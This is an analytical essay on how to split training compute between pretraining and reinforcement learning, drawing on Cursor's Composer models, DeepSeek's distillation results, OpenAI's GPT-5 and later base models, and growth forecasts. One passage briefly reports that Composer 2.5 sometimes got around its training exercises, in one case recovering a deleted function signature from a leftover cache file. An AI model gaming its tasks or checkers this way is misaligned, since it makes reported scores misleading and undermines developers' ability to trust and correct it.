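**One base model can serve many RL runs.** Suppose a developer uses the same base model for n specialized models, each with its own RL run of C FLOPs, and values their scores equally. The budget is then P + nC. Under the additive formula, pretraining still gets a/(a + b) of the total, and the n RL runs divide the rest. If the best overall share for RL is 25 percent and there are five runs, each gets 5 percent of the budget. Comparing just one run with the pretraining behind it would give an RL share of about 6 percent, which could make it look as if the developer was neglecting RL. DeepSeek used V3's base model for V3's final training, for R1-Zero and for R1,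 so the 1.5 percent for R1's run also compares a single run with pretraining that several models shared.

**RL needs tasks as well as compute.** Someone has to write or generate the problems and check that answers are marked correctly. Epoch AI warns that suitable hard problems may run short. Data can also cost more than the compute used to train on it. For models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* puts the compute for each training example at no more than 0.03 cents, compared with 0.1 cents for even cheap synthetic annotation. Its RL-based stage learns from annotated examples rather than long attempts at hard problems, so the balance would be different for the RL in this comparison. But if tasks cost as much as the compute that RL uses on them, a developer that puts 25 percent of its spending into RL spends only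 12.5 percent on RL compute.

**Experiments use more compute than the final run.** Development took up a larger share of Olmo 3's RL GPU-hours than of its pretraining GPU-hours. If the shares that Morrison and colleagues report applied to the 32-billion-parameter model, counting development would raise the GPU-hours for its later training from 9 percent of pretraining's to between 32 and 42 percent. A developer that budgets only for the final runs will set aside far too little for RL.

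**The RL budget has to be divided too.** Wilhelm and Kao point out that RL compute goes to generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. The share formula doesn't show how to divide compute among these tasks because it treats RL compute as a single quantity.

**The compute needed to serve a model after release favours smaller models trained for longer.** For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOPs, compared with 6N to pretrain on one. Serving the model has therefore taken as much compute as pretraining once users have generated three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 that minimize training compute.

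Accounting for serving compute could raise or lower RL's share of the training budget. RL can teach a model to reach the same score with fewer tokens. If serving would otherwise take 300 units of compute over the model's life, and more RL cuts the necessary tokens to a third, the extra RL saves 200 units, which could justify a large RL run. But if RL leads the model to reason for longer, serving takes more compute. A developer that expects heavy use should therefore choose its split by the total compute needed to reach a given score, including serving compute, which the formulas for a training budget leave out.

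## Whether heavy reinforcement learning can make up for a weaker base model

A developer without enough compute for a large pretraining run has to start from a smaller base model, or from one that another company has released, and try to make up the difference with RL, even if that isn't the best split of compute between the two stages. How much RL that takes depends on how far behind the developer is in pretraining and how much RL compute is needed to replace a given amount of pretraining compute. Whether the developer has enough compute to catch up also depends on how much RL its rival has done.

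### The price of a pretraining deficit

On the additive reading, the score is a ln P + b ln C. A base model with r times less pretraining loses a ln r points, and multiplying RL compute by m wins back b ln m. The two cancel when

m = r^(a/b)

With a quarter of its rival's pretraining, the developer needs 4 times as much RL as the rival if a/b is 1, 16 times as much if it is 2, and 64 times as much if it is 3. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a/b is 3. In the chess experiment, ten times as much RL made up for halving the pretraining, approximately, so making up for two halvings would take about 100 times as much RL.

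Using 64 times as much reinforcement learning compute may still be feasible if the original amount is small. The table shows how much total training compute a follower with a quarter of the leader's pretraining compute needs to match the leader, as a multiple of the leader's total.

| Leader's RL relative to its pretraining | a/b = 1 | a/b = 2 | a/b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
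| 10% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 8.1 | 32 |

The follower can catch up with a leader that has hardly used RL, and use less compute than the leader did, even at the worst of these exchange rates. Many developers had hardly used RL in early 2025. But the leader can add RL too. Each time the leader increases its RL compute tenfold, the follower must do the same to keep up, and the follower is already using far more RL compute.

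A positive interaction raises the price further, because the weaker base model gains less from each increase in RL. Let r_P and r_C be the returns to pretraining and RL at the leader's position, and d the interaction. The formula for S then gives

ln m = r_P ln r / (r_C − d ln r)

With the returns of 5 and 3 points used earlier, the follower needs the following multiples of the leader's RL compute:

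| Pretraining deficit | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 | 10 | 73 |
| 10 times | 9 | 46 | 15 million |
| 25 times | 13 | 214 | no finite amount |

At d = 1, the denominator reaches zero when the deficit is about 20-fold, and beyond that point RL adds nothing to the follower's score. If RL has a ceiling, no amount of it can reach a target above that ceiling, however RL and pretraining interact.

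### Twenty times the RL on one base

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has tried this approach on a commercial scale. It says its early training efforts were "bottlenecked by compute", and its Composer programming models have relied on unusually large amounts of post-training.

According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20 times further on the base model it had used for Composer 1, and post-training took more compute than pretraining that base model. If nearly all of the post-training compute went to RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining.

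Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the models on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, and on two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of reported software bugs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. All scores below are percentages from tests that Cursor ran with its own software.

| Model | Training | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
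|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | RL on an earlier base | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times the RL on the same base | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | As released by Moonshot AI | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 with more pretraining and RL | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Scores rose 6 to 9 points with the increase in RL. Some of that gain may have come from other changes, since Cursor also trained Composer 1.5 to summarize its own work when it ran out of context, so it could continue long tasks.

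At Ord's exchange rate, using 20 times the RL compute improves a model about as much as using 2.7 times the pretraining compute. If Cursor's RL compute rose from 5 to 100 percent of the pretraining amount, Cursor got that improvement with slightly less compute than a second pretraining run of the same size. Pretraining a new base model with 2.7 times the compute would have taken much more. Another twentyfold increase in RL would match another 2.7-fold increase in pretraining, but it would take 19 times the original pretraining compute. At that point, pretraining a better base model would take far less compute.

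### A new base for Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor switched to a different base model for Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has a mixture-of-experts design with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on each token. Cursor continued pretraining it on mostly code, then applied RL in simulated sessions of Cursor's own editor.

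Composer 2 beat Composer 1.5 by 17 points on CursorBench, 8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14 on Terminal-Bench. These gains don't isolate the effect of the better base, because Cursor also changed the later training. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as training the base model, Kimi K2.5.

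Cursor ran a smaller experiment to find out whether better pretraining leads to better RL results. It had four steps:

1. Start from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.
2. Continue pretraining it on code at three levels of compute, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
3. Give each of the three models the same short SFT and an identical RL run.
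4. Compare each model's loss on Cursor's own code after SFT with its reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

The models with lower loss earned higher rewards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush concludes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

That result supports doing more pretraining, but it doesn't distinguish between the three readings. A better base model can finish ahead even on the substitutive reading, and the experiment used only one amount of RL, so it can't show whether the better-pretrained models' lead grew or shrank during RL. It also covered only three models, and the extra pretraining was on code, so the result may reflect the relevance of the data, as in the controlled maths experiments.

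Before choosing Kimi K2.5 as its base model, Cursor compared it with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on coding knowledge, keeping track of changes to a file, and loss. It deliberately ignored their scores as coding agents because RL can change those abilities drastically. Kimi K2.5 answered 83 percent of the knowledge questions, compared with 69 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, although DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest loss on Cursor's code. Cursor also considered how efficiently each model ran on its systems. In effect, it looked for knowledge that RL would be slow to supply and was less concerned about skills that RL could teach.

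RL on Composer 2 raised both the average score and the best score among several attempts. Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new solution paths, but RL could also have made rare existing paths more common, as Cheng and colleagues' theory allows. Either way, RL produced some gains that might otherwise have required more pretraining.

### What the 85 percent includes

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Press accounts and independent testers repeated the claim that 85 percent of the model's compute was used after base training. According to Cursor's product page, that share went into "additional training and RL", which includes continued pretraining on code, so RL's own share could be much lower.

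Taken at face value, the figure means that Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 used 5.7 times as much compute as the base model's training. For Composer 2, the multiple was about 3. *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that both models start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, so Cursor roughly doubled its own training compute between the two.

Terminal-Bench scores rose by 7.6 points with that doubling. Composer 1.5 had gained 7.9 points with 20 times the RL. A better base may have made RL more productive, as the multiplicative reading predicts. But Cursor also improved the training, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks and adding hints at the points where the model went wrong in an attempt. The comparison can't separate these effects.

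Cursor also selected and created harder tasks during the run, because Composer was starting to solve most of the existing ones. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Composer 2.5 sometimes found ways around the exercise, in one case by recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. A follower that wants 64 times as much RL needs tasks that stay hard enough and checkers that the model can't trick.

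An 85 percent share is also poor evidence about how best to divide a compute budget, because Cursor got its base model free. Suppose effective compute is P^0.75 × C^0.25, as Ord's exchange rate implies, where P is pretraining compute and C is RL compute. If all of Cursor's own training was RL, a company starting from scratch could have matched Composer 2.5 with 41 percent of the combined compute used for the base model and Cursor's training, or about half of what Cursor itself used. If half of Cursor's training was continued pretraining, and that half counts fully as pretraining, starting from scratch would have taken 94 percent of the combined compute, which is more than Cursor used. Cursor has not published the breakdown needed to tell whether its heavy post-training saved compute.

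### How close Composer 2.5 came to the frontier

Cursor compared Composer 2.5 with two leading models at the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested Composer 2.5 independently using its Coding Agent Index, which averages three benchmarks. Its *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) placed the model third among the agents it had tested. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code and Cursor CLI* reports that the company later changed the index and tested all three models again inside Cursor's software.

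| Test | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, run by Cursor | 63.2 | 61.6 to 64.8 | 59.2 to 64.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, as listed by Cursor | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, as listed by Cursor | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| Coding Agent Index, May 2026 | 62 | 66 | 65 |
| Coding Agent Index 1.3, in Cursor's software | 38 | 45 | 46 |
| DeepSWE, part of index 1.3 | 16 | 32 | 37 |

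The ranges cover different settings for how long the model reasons. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at their highest settings in the May index and at medium settings in the last two rows.

Cursor's claim that Composer 2.5 is near the frontier holds on CursorBench, on SWE-bench Multilingual and in the May index. But Composer 2.5 trails GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's own table. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark that was not in the May index, it scored at most half as much as Opus 4.7, even though its rivals were not using their highest settings.

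The May result also depended heavily on one benchmark. Composer 2.5 scored 14 points higher than Composer 2 on the overall index, but its score rose from 12 to 47 percent on the hard bug-fixing problems and by only 2 or 3 points on the other two tests. Its additional RL may have suited the bug-fixing problems particularly well. Composer 2.5 did improve on DeepSWE, but from much further behind, since Composer 2 had scored zero.

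In May, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of 7 cents per task for Composer 2.5, compared with more than $4 for the versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that scored higher. These user prices include each company's margin, so they are only a loose guide to compute. But a gap this large is a reason a company might prefer heavy RL on a moderately sized base, even if the resulting model falls slightly short of the best score.

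### Training a larger model from scratch

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a "significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, using ten times as much total compute. By June, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, the planned model was to be about as large as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, use 10 to 20 times the compute of earlier Cursor models, and have uses beyond programming. Cursor expected to release it within weeks.

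On July 8, the two companies released Grok 4.5. Its timing, partner and description match those of the planned model, though Cursor has not explicitly said it is that model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that training included trillions of tokens from Cursor's users, along with research papers and science problems. RL followed, on tasks designed to be hard enough that even leading models failed them.

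Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but not its competitors' largest and latest models. Grok 4.5's CursorBench score is unreliable because Cursor accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of its own codebase, and the benchmark's tasks come from that codebase.

The company that had relied most openly on heavy post-training chose a larger base model once it had the compute, which is some evidence that it expected diminishing returns from more RL on Kimi K2.5. But it also had other reasons to switch, such as wanting a general-purpose model and facing criticism from users for not disclosing that Composer 2 started from a Chinese model. It has not abandoned the earlier approach either, since it plans to keep releasing models of Composer 2.5's size.

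### Distillation as a third route

A follower can also learn from the leader through distillation, in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes solutions and a weaker one, the student, learns to reproduce them through SFT. DeepSeek compared distillation with RL in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, using the same 32-billion-parameter base from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for both.

One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, programming and science problems. The other had no RL and learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared, mostly with R1. The table gives pass@1 in percent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

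| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base with RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B base with distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On AIME, the distilled student's score was 78 percent of the way from the RL-trained student's score to the teacher's. DeepSeek concluded that large-scale RL on a small model takes enormous compute and may still do worse than distillation. It also concluded that surpassing the best existing models may require stronger base models and more RL.

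In distillation, the student model doesn't have to search for correct solutions, because the teacher model supplies them. Training the teacher took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, counting DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and the R1 project, but the student's training compute figure includes none of those hours.

Distillation is easy to mistake for RL making up for a weaker base model. A distilled model reasons at length and scores well on maths, as an RL-trained one does, and its developer can truthfully attribute the improvement to post-training. But the improvement also depends on the teacher model's pretraining, so it doesn't show that RL can replace pretraining. If every leading developer stopped pretraining larger models, other developers would soon have no better teachers to distil from.

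DeepSeek's experiment doesn't cleanly test a compute deficit either. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. If Alibaba used all of its 18 trillion tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model, that model took about 3.5 × 10^24. In that case, the weaker base had about as much pretraining compute as the stronger one, and the difference lay in its architecture, its data or how efficiently its developer used them. DeepSeek also tested only one RL recipe, and a better one might have produced a stronger model from the same base.

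Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 uses "distillation" for a method in which the teacher is the same model with a hint added to its prompt, so the method doesn't transfer ability from a stronger model. Other models may have contributed less directly. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor did not disclose which model generated its synthetic tasks.

### What a lag can and can't show

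Open-weight models offer broader evidence of how well followers keep up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If open-weight developers have less pretraining compute, this short lag might suggest that RL has made up for it.

But better software could explain a lag of that length. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, three months of progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8. A follower with 1.8 times less pretraining and RL compute would match the leader's score three months later, without shifting any compute towards RL.

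Other combinations would produce the same lag. Take the additive formula with returns of 5 and 3 points, where effective compute is P^0.625 × C^0.375:

| Follower's pretraining compute | Follower's RL compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times less | the same | 3 months |
| the same | 4.6 times less | 3 months |
| 4 times less | 2.2 times more | 3 months |

Extra RL makes up for missing pretraining only in the last row. A lag is a single number, so it isn't enough to determine two separate compute ratios.

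Distillation can also shorten the lag by letting a follower learn from a closed model soon after its release. Secrecy can make the measured lag shorter than the technical one, because a closed developer may test a finished model for months before releasing it. The measured lag also depends on the test. In Artificial Analysis's later index, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scores 43 when it runs in Anthropic's coding software, between Opus 4.7's scores of 40 at its medium setting and 50 at its maximum, but far behind the newer Opus 5's 67. The lag could be quite different on a test of factual knowledge.

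Showing that RL made up for a weaker base model requires knowing the follower's pretraining and RL compute, ruling out help from a stronger teacher, and comparing the follower with a leader that used similar methods. Composer comes closer to meeting these conditions than most open-weight models because Cursor has given at least a rough compute share. But the leaders' compute is still unknown, and Cursor says only that Composer 2 is "likely smaller" than proprietary models of similar ability.

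### Catching up in one subject and in general

The evidence that Composer 2.5 nearly matches frontier models comes from programming. Even within programming, the gains were largest on tasks similar to those used in training. In Cursor's own tests, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports a higher SWE-bench Multilingual score for Kimi K2.5, 73.0 percent, which would reduce Composer 2's lead on that test to less than a point. Part of the improvement probably came from getting better at using Cursor's own software and handling the kinds of requests its users make.

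That is a good outcome for a company that sells a code editor. It can concentrate its extra pretraining and its RL tasks on coding, while the leader has to divide its effort among many subjects. The company's deficit in coding may then be much smaller than its deficit in total pretraining compute.

Matching the leader across many subjects is harder than matching it in one, because RL gains in one subject carry over only weakly to others, whereas a larger pretraining run can improve many subjects at once. Suppose the leader's RL in each subject takes 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining, and the follower has a fourfold pretraining deficit with a/b equal to 3. The follower can match the leader in one subject using 0.9 times the leader's total compute. If the leader trains on ten subjects and nothing carries over between them, its RL rises to 10 percent of its pretraining, and the follower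 needs 6 times the leader's total compute to match the leader in all ten.

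## Whether larger pretraining runs are still needed

OpenAI, one of the leaders that companies like Cursor were trying to catch up with, also turned to heavier post-training in 2025. After a very large pretraining run for GPT-4.5, it apparently built its next flagship, GPT-5, on a smaller one. Many observers concluded that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

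OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ord estimates that it used about ten times as much training compute as the original GPT-4. Users were disappointed, and OpenAI may have been too. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. This outside estimate covers only the final training run. Total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to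 about $9 billion.

Epoch AI explains the change in five steps:

1. Until reasoning models arrived, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes SFT and RL.
2. From about September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling the first costs an extra $400 million and tripling the second costs an extra $4 million.
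3. OpenAI couldn't quickly scale post-training up to GPT-4.5's level of compute. That would have taken more experiments and more high-quality tasks, and experiments are slower on a larger model.
4. It was also short of time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.
5. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, and released the result.

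The advantage in step 2 shrinks as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 percent to 100 percent of pretraining compute in eight months. Tripling it after that would double total training compute. Epoch AI concluded that this growth probably couldn't last much more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

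This account of OpenAI's motives is an inference from outside the company. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one if serving costs were its main concern. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training cuts the pretraining needed for the same performance about tenfold. This estimate matches Ho and Berg's central figure and is just as rough.

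### Why complements also predict a shift towards RL

A developer has a reason to cut pretraining if RL can substitute for it. But cutting pretraining can also make sense when the two are complements, if RL has had very little compute so far.

In the example, the developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, all of which is assumed to go to RL. If tripling either amount helps equally, an extra dollar of RL adds 100 times as much capability as an extra dollar of pretraining. To reach a given capability at the lowest cost, the developer should shift spending from pretraining to RL until an extra dollar of either adds the same amount. By the definition of the elasticity of substitution, σ, closing this 100-fold gap means dividing the ratio of pretraining to RL spending by 100^σ, so the best ratio is 100/100^σ. The table shows the cheapest way to match the original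 model's capability, assuming that σ is constant.

| Case | Pretraining | RL | Total | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | 1% |
| Complements, σ = 0.5 | $110 million | $11 million | $121 million | 9% |
| Cobb–Douglas, σ = 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |
| Substitutes, σ = 2 | $0.08 million | $7.8 million | $7.9 million | 99% |

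Pretraining falls and RL rises in all three cases, so we can't tell from GPT-5's smaller pretraining run which one applies. The cases differ in where the shift stops. If the two are complements, it stops while pretraining is still most of the budget, and both then grow in proportion as the budget grows. If they are close substitutes, pretraining almost disappears. So developers' choices after RL had caught up are better evidence than the shift itself.

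Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also attributes the early gains to a low starting point. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says a new technique often comes with an "overhang" of compute, data and efficiency improvements. His example is OpenAI's progress from o1-preview in September 2024 to o3 the following April.

### Three meanings of "stalled"

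In October 2025, Ord wrote that the scaling-up of pretraining had stalled. That could mean that the scaling law failed, that compute stopped growing, or that the gains were no longer worth the price. Ord distinguishes between these possibilities and accepts that the scaling law may well still hold, so that loss keeps falling with compute roughly as predicted by formulas like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues.

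Mark Chen, OpenAI's current chief research officer, is more confident. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he says that scaling laws have held for almost ten orders of magnitude and that he sees no reason for them to stop. He rejects the idea that pretraining is dead, arguing that researchers have predicted limits to scaling many times and that better engineering or a new insight has always overcome them. But he gives no loss figures for recent models, and his research programme depends on scaling.

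Ord estimates that pretraining compute for frontier models used to grow more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold. Epoch AI also found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year over that period, but they didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals.

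A shortage of chips explains much of the slowdown. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier generations. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. You estimates that the newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would need about 800,000 H100s for the same period. He thinks OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOPs would need at least 200,000, but even that would have used two fifths of OpenAI's chips for months, when it also needed them for experiments and serving users.

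McGrew, You and Epoch AI therefore expected pretraining to resume its growth. McGrew wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would grow again once reasoning reached the same diminishing returns, and You predicted that the next pretraining run of 10^27 FLOPs would come in 2027. One reader who replied to Ord argued that the RL scale-up of 2025 to 2027 is a one-time boost, after which pretraining will again drive more of the progress. Ord also says the slump may be temporary.

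They disagree more about whether the gains are worth the price. Ord thinks each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now brings smaller practical benefits, possibly because developers have already used the best text, such as books. He notes that OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, and he attributes the stall partly to the high cost of serving large models. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

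Neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 4 is a clean test of what more pretraining can add. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which on a logarithmic scale is only half the hundredfold increase of earlier generations. It also had little of the reasoning training that competing models had. If RL adds more to a better base, a large model with little RL will seem to have gained little from its extra pretraining, even though that pretraining would make later RL more effective. This explanation doesn't fit Grok 4, which had heavy RL. Some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were behind those of its rivals. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

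A more radical view is that RL can sustain progress without larger pretraining runs. One participant in the online debate argued that models may not need much more general ability, because RL can add specialized skills one at a time. If one of those skills is preparing training tasks for new kinds of work, models could keep extending their own abilities.

OpenAI's releases after GPT-5 give this view some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* lists four numbered releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If its description of GPT-5.5 is right, OpenAI produced GPT-5 and those four releases without fully retraining a base model. Better post-training probably accounts for much of their improvement, although OpenAI could also have continued pretraining an existing base, as Cursor did.

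RL also has limits that a better base model might help with. Mark Chen says RL is hardest to apply where experts disagree about quality, as in creative writing. Because RL gains carry over only weakly between subjects, developers relying on RL alone would need suitable tasks and checkers for each kind of work they wanted to improve.

### New base models in 2026

OpenAI was already rebuilding its pretraining effort in 2025. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025), Mark Chen said he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent the past half year "supercharging" it. Google had just released Gemini 3, and Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* describes the pressure this put on OpenAI. Chen said OpenAI could now match Gemini 3 on pretraining. SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on its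 own chips, called TPUs, so a shortage of Nvidia's GPUs would have held it back less.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, or "Spud", in April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had earlier told Kantrowitz that Spud was "a new base" that drew on about two years of research (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He said that RL would follow and that OpenAI would do much more of each step in later models.

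GPT-6 Astra came out in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called the training run behind the model its largest ever and said it used over 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI was right that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. But the run may have included a lot of RL, so the statement doesn't show that pretraining grew. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits major investments in pretraining, RL and alignment but doesn't say how much compute each received.

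The number of GPUs isn't enough to work out the missing figure, because OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted or how efficiently it used its chips. You estimates that a three-month run of 10^27 FLOPs would need at least 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 of the same chips would take about six months, and newer chips would take less time.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview may be the clearest case of gains from a larger model. Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that larger or better pretraining explains much of the improvement. He speculates, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply, that Mythos used around 10^27 FLOPs. That would be about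 a year earlier than You's forecast for a pretraining run of that size, though Greenblatt's figure may include RL.

A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers some indirect evidence that Mythos Preview's leap came from a larger base model. The comment quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 falls on the trend from before Mythos Preview. If a better RL method had caused the leap, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too, unless Anthropic had not yet applied the method to it. A larger base model would explain why Mythos Preview alone jumped ahead. But Anthropic may have used Mythos to help train Opus 4.7, which might otherwise have fallen below the trend.

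Anthropic later released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of what it calls a new large language model. It is unclear from that description whether Anthropic pretrained a new base model. Axios reports that Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. SpaceXAI's new model was Grok 4.5, developed with Cursor.

There are no published training-compute figures for these closed frontier models of 2026, and no reliable public breakdown between pretraining and RL. Developers returned to new base models after scaling up RL, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RL is a near-perfect substitute for pretraining. But a new base model can be better because of better data or algorithms, without using more compute. New base models are also consistent with both complements and the Cobb–Douglas case, since pretraining compute grows with the total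 compute budget in both.

### When text runs short

Developers may also use more RL because they are running out of good text for pretraining. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining on D tokens takes about 0.3D² FLOPs, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much text. A run of 10^26 FLOPs would use about 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports using for Qwen2.5. A run of 10^27 would need about 58 trillion, and a run of 10^28 about 183 trillion.

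If the developer can't find more text, it can still train a larger model on the same 18 trillion tokens. The table compares the two options using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. It shows how far each option's loss is above that of a perfect predictor, so lower is better.

| Pretraining compute | With enough new text | With text fixed at 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOPs | 0.114 | 0.114 |
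| 10^27 FLOPs | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| 10^28 FLOPs | 0.058 | 0.087 |

Without new text, the first tenfold increase in compute brings a little over half the improvement it would bring with new text, and the second brings just over a third. The formula's constants are uncertain, but the returns must shrink because a larger model can't remove the loss that comes from limited data.

Suppose a developer has used equal compute for pretraining and RL, and that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would add 5 points while a tenfold increase in RL compute would add 3. Extra compute is better used on pretraining as long as there is new text. Once new text runs out, if pretraining's return falls in line with the smaller improvements in loss, it drops to about 2.9 points over the first tenfold increase and 1.8 over the second. The developer should then put extra compute into RL, even though RL still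 adds only 3 points, less than pretraining on new text would have.

RL may run short of data too. Epoch AI lists the supply of both high-quality pretraining data and RL environments (tasks paired with a way to check the results) as a possible limit on future training.

Developers can also use a larger model to generate synthetic text for pretraining a smaller one. As with distillation, the smaller model then depends on the larger one's training, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's compute total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

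## What each reading implies for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often treat training compute as one quantity that grows about fourfold a year. If pretraining and RL compute grow at different rates, the pace of progress depends on which grows faster and how the two combine.

### Growth rates under each reading

Suppose the score follows the additive formula, a ln P + b ln C, where P is pretraining compute and C is RL compute, with the illustrative values a = 2 and b = 1. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold in a year, the score rises by 3 ln 4, or about 4.2 points. If pretraining compute grows fourfold but RL compute grows 100-fold because it is catching up from a low base, the score rises by 2 ln 4 + ln 100, or about 7.4 points, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If pretraining compute stops growing while RL compute still grows fourfold, the score rises by ln 4, or about 1.4 points,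 which is one third as fast as in the first case.

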